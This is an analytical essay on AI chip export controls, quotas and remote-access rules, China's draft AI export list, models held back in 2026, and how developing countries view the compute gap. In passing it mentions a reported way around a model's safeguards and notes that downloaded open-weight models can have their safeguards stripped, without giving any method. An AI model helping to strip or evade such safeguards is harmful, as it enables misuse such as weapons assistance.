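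India did get a Cray, though the popular version of the story leaves this out. After long negotiations, the United States sold India a smaller model with conditions on its use, and the weather service in Delhi was running it by the end of the decade. The refusal also did not start Indian work on parallel computers, since the National Aerospace Laboratories in Bangalore had built one in 1986, but it probably brought that work money and urgency.

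PARAM also depended on imports. Its first processors were transputers, which anyone could buy from the British company Inmos. A later model used processors from the American company Sun, and the one that ranked 171st in the world in 2003 used IBM's. Washington had withheld the finished machine but not the parts, so Indian engineers needed only to work out how to connect the parts and write the software. They did this impressively, but their success offers little reassurance to a country that cannot buy the chips. More than thirty years later, India still imports its most advanced processors.

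French cotton fits the same pattern. Until 1843 Britain banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of the skilled workers who ran them, which slowed French spinners for decades. But French workshops could build the machines from wood and metal once they had the designs and some experienced help. If the machines had needed a part that only one factory in the world could make, the Napoleonic blockade would have protected an industry that had no way to get them.

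### Chinese companies under American controls

China is the largest current test, because the United States has restricted sales to some Chinese companies for years and has controlled advanced AI chips since October 2022. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and colleagues studied American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. These suppliers cut ties with Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not target, which left a gap in the Chinese market that others could try to fill. The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5%, a combined loss of $130 billion in market value.

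In *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (2024), Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei used patents to measure how far China and the United States had separated in each field of technology. Where they had separated more, Chinese companies took out more patents but became less productive and less valuable. Both can happen together because a company that has to reinvent something it used to buy will file patents along the way, but its engineers could have spent those years on something new. The study mostly covers the period before the controls on AI chips, though, and separation has causes other than American policy.

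One embargo can affect firms in the same country very differently. Cambricon, a Beijing company that designs AI chips, sold more than 40 times as much in the first half of 2025 as a year earlier. Its customers could no longer count on buying from Nvidia, and the government wanted them to buy Chinese chips. The AI boom would have raised Cambricon's sales anyway, and the company had itself lost access to foreign chip factories, but the controls removed its strongest competitor. DeepSeek, by contrast, needs chips to train its models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips.

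Refusing to sell a product protects local companies that make a rival to it and handicaps local companies that use it. The same applies to finished models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, which leaves more customers for Chinese chatbots.

Revenue at Huawei, the telecoms company, fell by 29% in 2021, after American rules cut it off from the Taiwanese factories that made its best chips. In 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, and by 2024 it had regained most of the lost revenue. Throughout this period it spent more than a fifth of its revenue on research, which few companies anywhere, and none in Kenya, could have afforded.

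### Why the same refusal shelters China and excludes Kenya

A factory for leading-edge chips costs roughly $20 billion. If China lost its foreign supply and its companies wanted a million AI chips a year, the cost of the factory spread over five years would be $4,000 a chip, which is modest when such chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars. If Kenya wanted a thousand chips a year, the same factory would cost $4 million a chip, so no Kenyan company would build it, however long the embargo lasted.

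The calculation makes both countries look better placed than they are, because it leaves out the machines China cannot buy and the thousands of engineers Kenya does not have. Before the controls, China already had chip factories, universities that train people to run them, and a government able to absorb years of losses. Losing foreign chips works partly like a very high import tariff for China, but Kenya would simply have a shortage, and data scientists in Nairobi would do without or rent what they could from abroad.

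Many countries are between the two. India has the market and the engineers but no leading-edge chip factory, so it would probably respond as it did with PARAM and do well at whatever it could build from parts still on sale. Small countries could pool their demand, but in this example even fifty countries the size of Kenya would face a cost of $80,000 a chip.

A small country's best hope under an embargo may be that another large country develops the denied technology itself. If American controls lead China to build a strong chip industry, Kenya gains a second supplier. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, Kenya would lose that option, because China would join the United States in refusing outsiders by default. That would be considerably worse for Kenya than the current rivalry.

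### When AI itself removes a rung

Economists also worry that poor countries could lose a route to development for reasons unrelated to treaties. Many have tried to grow by selling cheap labour to the world, first in clothing and electronics factories and more recently in call centres, bookkeeping and software. The Philippines employs well over a million people in outsourced services. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), warn that AI could undo this strategy by reducing the need for labour, the resource poor countries have most of to sell.

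Suppose that answering customers' calls costs an American company $20 an hour in Ohio and $5 in Manila. If software can do the work for $1, the company has no reason to move it to Manila, and low wages no longer give the Philippines an advantage.

The early evidence was less bleak. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2023), studied 5,179 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their employer introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 14% more problems an hour, and the newest agents 34% more. An employer could then hire fewer people, or could win more business through better service. But the assistant only suggested replies to human agents, while current systems can handle many conversations alone, so the result is a poor guide to how many jobs will remain.

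These losses would happen even without restrictions on AI, as long as companies in rich countries have good models and use them. A compute ceiling might slow the losses by delaying models that could do the harder jobs, though existing models would keep replacing workers. Supply denial could make matters worse, because a Philippine company without chips would find it harder to switch from selling labour to selling AI services.

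A grace period would hardly touch the problem, because the decision to replace the call centre would still rest with the company in Ohio.

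## AI controls in force and the measured gap between countries

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, the broadest AI export control any government has tried. The rule put every country into one of three groups and set how many advanced chips companies could sell to each. Perkins Coie, an American law firm, lists the groups, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) gives the limits.

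| Group | Countries | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies, such as Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No limit |
| Second | All others, including Kenya, India, Brazil and Poland | A national quota worth about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027 |
| Third | Macau and more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo | Licences refused by default |

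Countries in the second group could get more chips in several ways. The White House (2025) said a government could double its quota by aligning its technology controls with Washington's. A local company that met American security standards could have its own allowance, equivalent to up to 320,000 chips. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the quota. Once a country had used up its quota, the Bureau would refuse further applications.

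American cloud companies could also build in second-group countries, within limits. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that they had to keep half their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one of those countries. The White House described one aim as "keeping frontier training at home".

The quota would have made little difference to Kenya. CSIS estimates that 50,000 H100s would cost roughly $1.25 billion, about 1% of Kenya's annual GDP. The best-known Kenyan project on that scale was a data centre that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced in 2024, and Microsoft could have applied to use its allowance there. A Kenyan university could have bought 1,700 chips a year without asking permission. Scher and colleagues propose a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, and at the chip speeds they assume, 1,700 chips would reach it in about a week.

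CSIS judged that the rule would hurt Malaysia most. Malaysia's data centres drew 100 megawatts in 2023, and analysts expected them to draw about 3,500 by 2027, which would have made the country the third-largest data-centre host in the world. CSIS also found that some countries would gain, because buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had previously needed a licence for any advanced chip and would now have a quota.

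The quota was a fixed amount of processing power. CSIS calculates that a country could fill it with 50,000 H100s or about 13,000 of the newer GB300s. It calls this a shrinking cap, which is a little misleading because both sets of chips do the same amount of work. But a country at its quota would fall behind its rivals. Chip performance has doubled every 1.9 years, according to the research institute Epoch AI, so a rival that replaced its old chips one for one would triple its computing power in three years, while the country at its quota would gain none. Of all the AI controls so far, this one came closest to entrenching a lead in the strict sense, because the rule itself would have widened the gap for any country rich enough to reach the limit.

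No country ever reached its quota. Companies had 120 days before they had to comply, and on 13 May 2025, two days before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had protested against it. The quotas therefore cannot explain any of the current gap, except through projects that investors may have dropped while they expected the rule to apply.

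### What replaced the quotas

The replacement took 18 months. For much of that time the old rule had not been formally repealed, and Pillsbury, another law firm, wrote that companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring it. The Commerce Department sent a new rule for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In January it had also revised its policy on licences for advanced chips, so that officials would consider sales of some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal.

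The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended the quotas when it took effect on 19 November 2026. It replaces the worldwide licence requirement with two narrower controls.

A Chinese company that cannot import American chips can still use them remotely by renting them in a data centre abroad. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that they know will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold, which works out at about 760 H100 chips. Data centres that already have such customers must get a licence within 90 days to keep them. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

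The other control covers five countries through which Washington suspects chips are reaching China: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips there, unless the buyer is an American company or belongs to one. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.

Microsoft could import chips for its own data centre in Jakarta after some paperwork, while the supplier to an Indonesian-owned data centre next door would have to apply to Washington and wait. Indonesia would do well in statistics on chip location in both cases, but the rule favours foreign ownership of what gets built there. For a country that hopes to develop its own AI companies, ownership could matter more than the number of chips.

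The effect of the remote-access control is harder to predict. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of Malaysian data center capacity by 2027. If the control forces ByteDance to leave, the Malaysian owners will lose a very large customer, but other tenants might get the space more cheaply.

A Kenyan company can generally buy the best American chips if it can pay for them, because Kenya is neither one of the five countries nor among those that already needed a licence. Most African countries are therefore formally better off than they would have been under the quotas of 2025. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the United States wants the world to adopt its technology for legitimate commercial purposes, and the new rule is broadly consistent with that. Washington is now mainly trying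 to stop China from getting chips through other countries, and it restricts the countries where it thinks this is happening.

### China's draft list

China proposed controls of its own on 16 October 2026. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, software agents and large computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad. Foreigners could still use the same model through a website, an app or a programming interface, with the Chinese company doing the computing.

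The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

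The draft's text treats all foreign countries alike, but its effects would be uneven because poorer countries have more reason than rich ones to rely on free Chinese models. A Kenyan hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines needs a model it can install, which is the kind of access the draft would control. An office that only needs help writing letters could keep using the website. The effects depend largely on how officials use the simplified procedure for open-source releases, which nobody can judge until the list is final.

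### Models held back in 2026

Governments and companies have also begun to restrict finished models. In April 2026 Anthropic voluntarily limited access to Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, to selected partners, The Information reported.

Two months later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls, in a letter described in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

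The order distinguished between Americans and foreigners, but the company said that to comply it had to switch both models off for all customers, so at first Americans lost access too. The company's older models kept working everywhere.

Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable's safeguards. It replied that the method had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. In late June the authorities let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, and for a few days only Americans had access. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that Fable returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, a power some European lawmakers called a "kill switch".

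The delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was less severe. The company said in a blog post, reported by Fortune (2026) and other outlets, that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number at around 20 organisations, all approved by the government. Nearly everyone else, inside and outside the United States, had to wait about two weeks. OpenAI agreed to the delay but, according to DW, said that such reviews should not become the long-term default.

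A White House official insisted that OpenAI had never needed permission. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the official as saying that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies", and notes that an executive order of 2 June bars compulsory licensing of new models. But the same administration had forced Anthropic's models off the market ten days after that order, which gives foreign customers good reason to doubt how secure their access is.

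The delays were short. The executive order set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government a model up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. A month's wait would hardly change a country's economic prospects, but it could matter in cybersecurity, because a model that finds software flaws helps its first users repair their systems. If American banks got such a model a month before Kenyan banks, criminals with a similar model would find the Kenyan banks easier to rob.

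### How large the gap is

The commonly cited figure of 75% for the American share of the world's AI computing power comes from a database of about 500 AI supercomputers that Epoch AI published in 2025. The same database gives China 15%. Epoch compiled it from company announcements, news reports and other public records, and estimated each machine's performance from the number and type of its chips. Epoch estimates that the database covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total. Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose their machines, so China's true share may be higher.

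CSIS instead measures the electrical capacity of AI data centres, using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis. By this measure, the United States had over 50% in early 2025, and the Diffusion Rule's whole first group had more than 75%. The two estimates of the American share differ a good deal, partly because an old data centre can draw as much power as a new one while doing much less computing. In both estimates, the rest of the world has very little. For 2025 to 2027, CSIS expected North America to have about four times the planned capacity of Asia, and about four times that of Europe and the Middle East combined, with Latin America further behind and Africa barely featuring.

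To find out which countries have AI data centres, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute checked where the largest cloud companies offered AI chips for rent, and in 2025 found locations in only 32 countries, about one in six. The count leaves out university machines, private clusters and small local providers, so the remaining countries lack a large public cloud with AI chips but may have other AI hardware.

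All these figures record where chips are located, which is a poor guide to who uses them. A company in Nairobi can rent chips in Frankfurt, and ByteDance uses many of the chips in Malaysia. Location does show who could cut off supply and which country's courts and regulators have power over it.

The gap in developing models is even wider. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and 3 from Europe. Epoch's staff choose which models count as notable, based on criteria such as improving on the best previous result, being heavily cited or costing a great deal to train. A small Swahili model that thousands of people rely on could easily meet none of these criteria. The count is a reasonable measure of who works at the frontier but gives little information about useful work elsewhere.

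The gap in use is much narrower. Microsoft estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the richer countries it groups as the Global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the Global South. The difference had been almost a percentage point smaller six months earlier. Microsoft adjusts data from its own products for how many people in each country use other devices or have no internet access. The African figures are the least certain because they depend heavily on this adjustment, as most people there go online by phone and few own a Windows computer.

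Counts of users also give equal weight to someone who asks one question a month and a programmer who runs AI agents all day. Anthropic's Economic Index comes closer to measuring how heavily people use AI. It divides each country's share of the use of Claude, the company's chatbot, by its share of the world's working-age population, so 1 means average use. In September 2025 Israel scored 7, India 0.27 and Nigeria about 0.2. An average Israeli of working age thus used Claude about 35 times as much as an average Nigerian. That ratio overstates the gap in AI use to the extent that Nigerians prefer other, cheaper chatbots, but it still fits the pattern of light use that Comin and Mestieri found for electricity and cars.

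China is the exception among countries outside the first group. Epoch compared when American and Chinese models reached the same level on an index that combines many tests, and found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. It estimated that open-weight models, from any country, lagged by about three months in late 2025. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and remain some months behind.

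The lag may be longer than these comparisons suggest, because American laboratories have stronger unreleased models and a developer can train a model to do well on published tests without making it equally good at real work. But seven months is short compared with the decades electricity took to reach poor countries, so it would be inaccurate to describe China as shut out.

### How much of the gap the controls cause

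No published study isolates the effect of export controls on poor countries' access to AI, so the evidence has to come from the timing of the controls, comparisons between countries, and what else poor countries lack.

The timing suggests that the controls are not the main cause of the gap. The United States began restricting advanced AI chips in October 2022, mainly to China, and extended the restrictions to other embargoed countries a year later. African countries had almost no AI computing power before the first restrictions, and most of them have never needed a licence for these chips.

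A rough count supports this. If 32 countries had public AI data centres in 2025, more than 150 did not. About two dozen countries were under arms embargoes, and about two dozen more, mostly in the Middle East and Central Asia, needed a licence for advanced chips. Even if none of those countries had a public AI data centre, over a hundred others had none either, although they could buy the chips freely, so the controls cannot have caused the lack of data centres there.

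Comparing neighbours gives a similar result. Zimbabwe and the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) are in the barred group, while Zambia, which borders both, is not. If the controls were decisive, Zambia should be well ahead, but it does not have a large AI industry either. The comparison is crude because war and financial sanctions also hold back some barred countries. That should make the controls look more harmful than they are, so the lack of a large difference is stronger evidence against a large effect. But when both countries have almost no AI industry, even a harmful rule has almost nothing to reduce. The controls might begin to matter just as a country such as the DRC became able to afford the chips.

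Restrictions have a more visible effect on which AI people use. OpenAI does not offer its services in Cuba or Belarus. Microsoft estimated that the Chinese company DeepSeek had about half the chatbot market in both, far more than in most countries. Cubans lost a choice of supplier but kept access to a good chatbot, which they would have lost if China had enforced the same restriction.

Interest rates and electricity prices also affect access to computing power. Suppose a company borrows $42.5 million for five years to buy 1,700 H100s. It would pay about $9.8 million a year at 5% interest and about $12.7 million at 15%, a common rate for African businesses. The chips and their cooling might draw 2.4 megawatts, or 21 million kilowatt-hours a year. That electricity would cost $1.7 million in Ohio at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour and $3.4 million in Nairobi at 16 cents. A Nairobi company borrowing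 at 15% would therefore pay roughly 40% more a year than an Ohio company borrowing at 5% for the same computing power, even without government restrictions.

A large AI data center also needs reliable electricity. A full Diffusion Rule quota of 50,000 H100s would draw about 70 megawatts, or some 3% of Kenya's peak demand. Kenya could probably supply that from its geothermal fields, but in countries with daily blackouts the data center's owner would also have to build a power station. The price of chips makes little difference to the roughly 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa who have no electricity at all.

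Skills and language matter more for developing AI models than for using them. Engineers who can train large models often leave Nairobi for California, where they can earn many times as much. Swahili training data is also scarce. The language has well over 50 million speakers but makes up less than a tenth of one percent of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages that developers use for training, while English makes up more than two-fifths. Models therefore tend to work worse in Swahili, and Kenyans who speak little English get less from them. Ending all US export controls would not eliminate either problem.

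Income seems to explain much of this. In Anthropic's index, a country whose income per head is 1% higher tends to use Claude about 0.7% more. This is a correlation, and rich countries also have better schools and faster internet. But income predicts a country's use of AI quite well without any information about American export policy.

The controls have mattered much more to countries close enough to the frontier to be limited by them, above all China. Economists could use the November rule to measure the effect on countries in between. Indonesian companies now need licences while Philippine companies do not, so economists could compare how many chips locally owned firms in each country import over the next few years. However, Washington chose Indonesia because it suspected that chips were being sent on to China, so a fall in Indonesian imports might only mean that the smuggling had stopped.

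The claim that restrictions cause the gap is therefore weak for the poorest countries today. It is stronger for Malaysia, Indonesia and others that have money, electricity and plans. It could also become true of Kenya later, if the country overcame its other problems and then faced a quota like that of 2025. CSIS makes the related political point that telling countries they may not try is very different from telling them they were never likely to win.

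### What open-weight models can and cannot make up for

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, a company in Nairobi that depended on it had to find a replacement that evening, while a company running a downloaded model would not have been affected.

A computer that can run a small open-weight model may not be able to run the strongest ones. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up about 4 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop. The strongest open-weight models can have a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at the same compression. That would fill most of the memory of eight H100s, which cost about $250,000 at the price Scher and colleagues give. Few of the African data scientists in the Zindi study could afford them.

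They can rent one, however, and open weights make renting cheaper. Only OpenAI sets the price of its closed models, but anyone with enough chips may host an open one, so hosts compete on price. A Kenyan hospital could choose a host in South Africa or Europe, or share a local machine with other hospitals. Open weights therefore narrow the gap in use even for people who never download them.

Published models help less with development. A Kenyan team can train one further on Swahili medical notes, perhaps with only a few chips for a few days, and the result could be the best tool in the world for that job. But the original developer usually keeps the training data and much of the method private, so the team can't learn from the parameters alone how to build the next model from scratch. Building it would also take thousands of chips and people who had done it before. The team will therefore depend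 on a developer in Hangzhou or California deciding to publish again.

The Diffusion Rule deliberately left this route open. It required a licence to export the parameters of the most powerful closed models, and the default was to refuse companies based outside the first group. It did not restrict the publication of open models. The licence requirement also loosened as open models improved, because it exempted any closed model trained with less computation than would be needed to match the best published model. CSIS expected the rule to push excluded countries towards open-source AI, where China is the main contributor. The November 2026 rule abolished this licence category along with the quotas.

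A treaty could close the route. The safety case for doing so is serious, because anyone who downloads a model can try to strip out its safeguards, for example to get help with making weapons. If all developers stopped publishing new weights tomorrow, existing copies would keep working, but a three-month lag behind the frontier would grow to 27 months after two years. Kenyan users would have to choose between an ageing model they control and a current one that a foreign government could switch off.

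If the treaty also capped compute, the lag would grow more slowly, because the leaders would improve their models through better methods and further training rather than by making them larger. Closing off open weights harms latecomers most when the leaders remain free to advance. A treaty could limit that harm by restricting only the most dangerous models, as the Diffusion Rule did with closed models, and letting developers publish the rest.

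## What governments, civil society and publics in the Global South say

Delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the United Nations. Speakers had three minutes each, or five if they led a government or spoke for a group. Organisers switched off the microphone when time ran out, and cut off the Republic of Congo's foreign minister mid-sentence.

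The Group of 77, the largest bloc of developing countries at the UN, has more than 130 members and usually speaks jointly with China. In a statement delivered by Uruguay, the Group of 77 (2026) warned that AI governance "cannot succeed if it is shaped only by those who already possess" the greatest capabilities. It complained that computing power, data, models and expertise are highly concentrated. It asked for training, technology transfer, voluntary funding and "policy space", meaning freedom for its members to choose their own policies. The statement did not mention export controls, limits on training or later deadlines.

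This differs from the charge critics make against AI treaties. The Group of 77 complained about an existing gap and feared that new rules would come without help to close it. Its silence on deadlines is only weak evidence that its members would reject a deadline, since nobody had offered them a treaty limiting AI. A bloc that large can also state only what all its members accept. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out that Uruguay's own statement called for AI grounded in human rights law, but the one it delivered for the Group didn't mention human rights.

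Some ministers were blunter when speaking for their own countries. At a UN Security Council session in September, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC), Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said developing countries could not be reduced to "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Dunya News, reports that Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, said 128 delegations had raised AI at the UN this year, up from five delegations four years ago. The DRC is one of the countries to which the United States refuses advanced chips by default, but the complaint Reuters quotes was about who sets the standards.

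### Five complaints and what would answer them

The most direct objection from governments to being denied hardware came from the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China and Zambia founded in 2024. Zambia's ambassador, speaking for the group, said all countries have an equal right to design, develop, deploy and use AI. She also urged states not to impose unilateral economic measures that break international law, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. She named no country, but the obvious target is the American chip controls, which a grace period in a treaty would not lift.

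Cost came up far more often. Marc-Alexandre Doumba, Gabon's minister for the digital economy, said that low- and middle-income countries "can't even aspire" to do AI as the big economies do, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*. He wants smaller systems that suit local needs. Libya's head of state, Mohamed Menfi, said Africa had fewer than 2% of the world's data centres. He blamed unaffordable infrastructure and a lack of researchers, but also others' unwillingness to share. Lesotho's deputy prime minister asked for open models, which she said lower costs and reduce dependence. A treaty that stopped developers from publishing open weights would deny these governments something they want.

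The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, has proposed a Global Fund for AI that would help developing countries pay for skills, data and computing power. In New Delhi in February he put the fund's size at $3 billion, according to a policy brief by the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries. American private investors invested about the same amount in AI every four days in 2025. The fund is still a proposal, and in July Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for it, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

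Many governments also object that others make the rules without them. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from Britain's 2023 safety summit. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had taken part in none of them, while the G7 countries had taken part in all seven. Countries that do attend meetings may still have little influence. At a 2025 summit where 170 countries were represented, the head of the UN's telecommunications agency said that over 100 countries lacked a meaningful voice, according to Digital Watch's *AI Governance Dialogue*.

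The AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first of its series in the Global South, brought in some countries that had taken no part in the seven earlier initiatives. By March, 92 countries had signed its declaration, the South Centre reports. Only 75 of the UN's 193 members had taken part in any of the earlier initiatives, so more than a dozen of the signatories must have been new. The declaration's first theme is "democratising AI resources", but its language is aspirational and the initiatives it describes are largely voluntary.

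That fits a pattern that Cai and Guan (2026), two researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, describe in *The Differentiated Global South*. They write that developing countries have the strongest voice in bodies such as the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding, and the weakest in technical standards committees and export-control arrangements, where decisions matter most. A grace period would not change this imbalance.

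Some also object to standards that foreigners designed for foreign conditions. Eswatini's prime minister, Russell Dlamini, said in Geneva that small developing states must not become mere consumers of technology "trained on realities unlike their own". *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), from the think tank South Centre, calls for rules that can work together without being identical, and for developing countries to help set safety standards.

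Cai and Guan warn that a country copying the European Union's AI law may face the costs of compliance before it has much of an AI industry to regulate. They recommend "phased governance pathways" for countries with little capacity, which is the closest any of these proposals comes to a grace period. Five more years to set up an AI regulator would help Kenya somewhat, because it could train staff and learn from other countries' mistakes. But the standard would still be a foreign one unless Kenya had a part in revising it.

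A grace period best addresses the complaint that rules might limit development before it has begun. "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning," Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. He added that countries must first be able to seize the technology's opportunities (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). A later deadline gives them that freedom for a while, but a country that still has no AI industry when the deadline arrives will have gained little.

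A grace period therefore addresses the complaint about future development for a time, and it eases the complaint about foreign standards. It does almost nothing about chips, money or votes, and the Group of 77's statement was mainly about money and a say in decisions.

### Critics who want restrictions of their own

Some of the fiercest critics of inequality in AI also want AI itself restricted. In a joint statement before the Geneva meeting, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, both networks of civil-society groups from developing countries, wrote that AI innovation has "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development". They argue that the South supplies minerals, energy and badly paid labour for AI but has no power over it.

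In *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance ask governments to apply the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities to AI. Under this principle, which comes from environmental law, all states share a duty, but how much each owes depends on its means and its past contribution to the problem. The two networks want rich countries to support AI infrastructure and models that people in the South control. They also propose a global facility for public compute, in which a central hub would coordinate research centres that scientists from developing countries could use.

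The same statement calls for a worldwide moratorium on selling and using AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights, as quoted in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026). The examples include remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons.

Calling for a moratorium does not make these groups supporters of a compute ceiling. The moratorium would cover particular uses of AI, such as facial recognition, which even a small model can do. It would apply equally to police in Nairobi and New York, whereas a ceiling mainly stops newcomers from repeating what the leaders have already done. The groups use the principle of differentiated responsibilities to ask for support, not later deadlines. Still, they clearly object to who holds power over AI rather than to limits as such.

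Some governments take a similar position. Dlamini wants AI rules that officials can enforce nationally and across borders, because he thinks voluntary principles are not enough. He also said AI systems must not determine their own growth outside human authority, a concern similar to the one behind the strictest treaty proposals. But El Salvador's vice president, Félix Ulloa, told the same meeting that the challenge was not to slow technological progress.

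People in developing countries could resent American control of AI and still have their own reasons to want tighter rules on it. When the UN's new scientific panel on AI presented its first findings in Geneva, its working group on security said the risks fall disproportionately on the Global South, where countries rely heavily on foreign software and have less capacity to repair the damage. Another working group cited an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had had their images manipulated into sexual deepfakes.

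### Countries with different things to lose

Cai and Guan divide the countries of the Global South into four types by what they can do with AI and what their governments want from it.

| Type | Examples | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Most members of the African Union | Use AI for development |
| Rule-balancing | The countries of ASEAN, the South-East Asian bloc | Adopt outside rules on safety and compliance without choosing one great power's model |
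| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates | Control their own technology and rules |
| External-embedding | Pacific and Caribbean island states | Work through regional and UN frameworks |

The types are rough, since South Africa and Lesotho both belong to the African Union but have very different economies. They still help identify who would benefit from a grace period. Cai and Guan write that many developing countries are less concerned with catastrophic risks from frontier models than with crop warnings, public health, schooling and digital identity. Such work rarely requires a training run above any proposed ceiling, so a country like Lesotho would have little use for an exemption.

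Saudi Arabia could use the exemption. Its communications minister said in Geneva that the kingdom plans to reach 6 gigawatts of computing capacity in the next few years. That would power roughly four million H100 chips, which together could in principle reach Scher and colleagues' proposed ceiling of 10^24 operations in about four minutes. Saudi Arabia belongs to the Group of 77 and is an Article 5 country under the Montreal Protocol. If an AI treaty defined developing countries as that protocol does, the exemption might most benefit a rich state that could quickly build very large models.

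India's government also wants to build its own AI industry. India refused to join the nuclear treaty because it created two classes of states, and would probably resist an AI treaty that did the same. Brazil has little chance of matching the leaders, but it has some of the world's largest reserves of rare earths, minerals used in chips and batteries. Celso Amorim, President Lula's chief foreign-policy adviser, called these minerals strategic and described Latin America and Europe as bystanders in the race between the United States and China, according to The Star's *Latin America and Europe are bystanders in the US-China AI race* (2026). Threatening to withhold rare earths might win Brazil better terms, much as India and China won money for the ozone treaty by staying out. For that to work, Brazil would need customers who could not easily buy elsewhere.

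Governments also disagree about whom to work with. Ulloa spoke proudly of El Salvador joining Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, while Enkhbayar said Mongolia was ready to develop AI with China. Cai and Guan think the Global South is unlikely to become a third pole alongside the United States and China. They expect looser alliances on practical matters, such as affordable computing power, open models and data in local languages.

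### China's two roles

China supplies AI to developing countries and presents itself as the champion of their equal access to it. Huawei and Alibaba rent out computing power across South-East Asia, the Middle East and Africa, and Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. In July 2025 Beijing proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably headquartered in Shanghai, and a year later Cai and Guan described preparations for it as intensive. Xi Jinping opened the 2026 Shanghai conference, and the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand attended, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026).

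American policy has made the Chinese offer more attractive. In June 2026, days after Washington's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, the G7 discussed giving "trusted partners" access to American models. China's top diplomat called instead for a global AI cooperation body (Stan, 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*). In Geneva, Ambassador Jia Guide said countries have the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides" (Xinhua, 2026, *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue*). A month later, Reuters reported on the American draft that would exclude countries from Washington's coalition if they joined China's.

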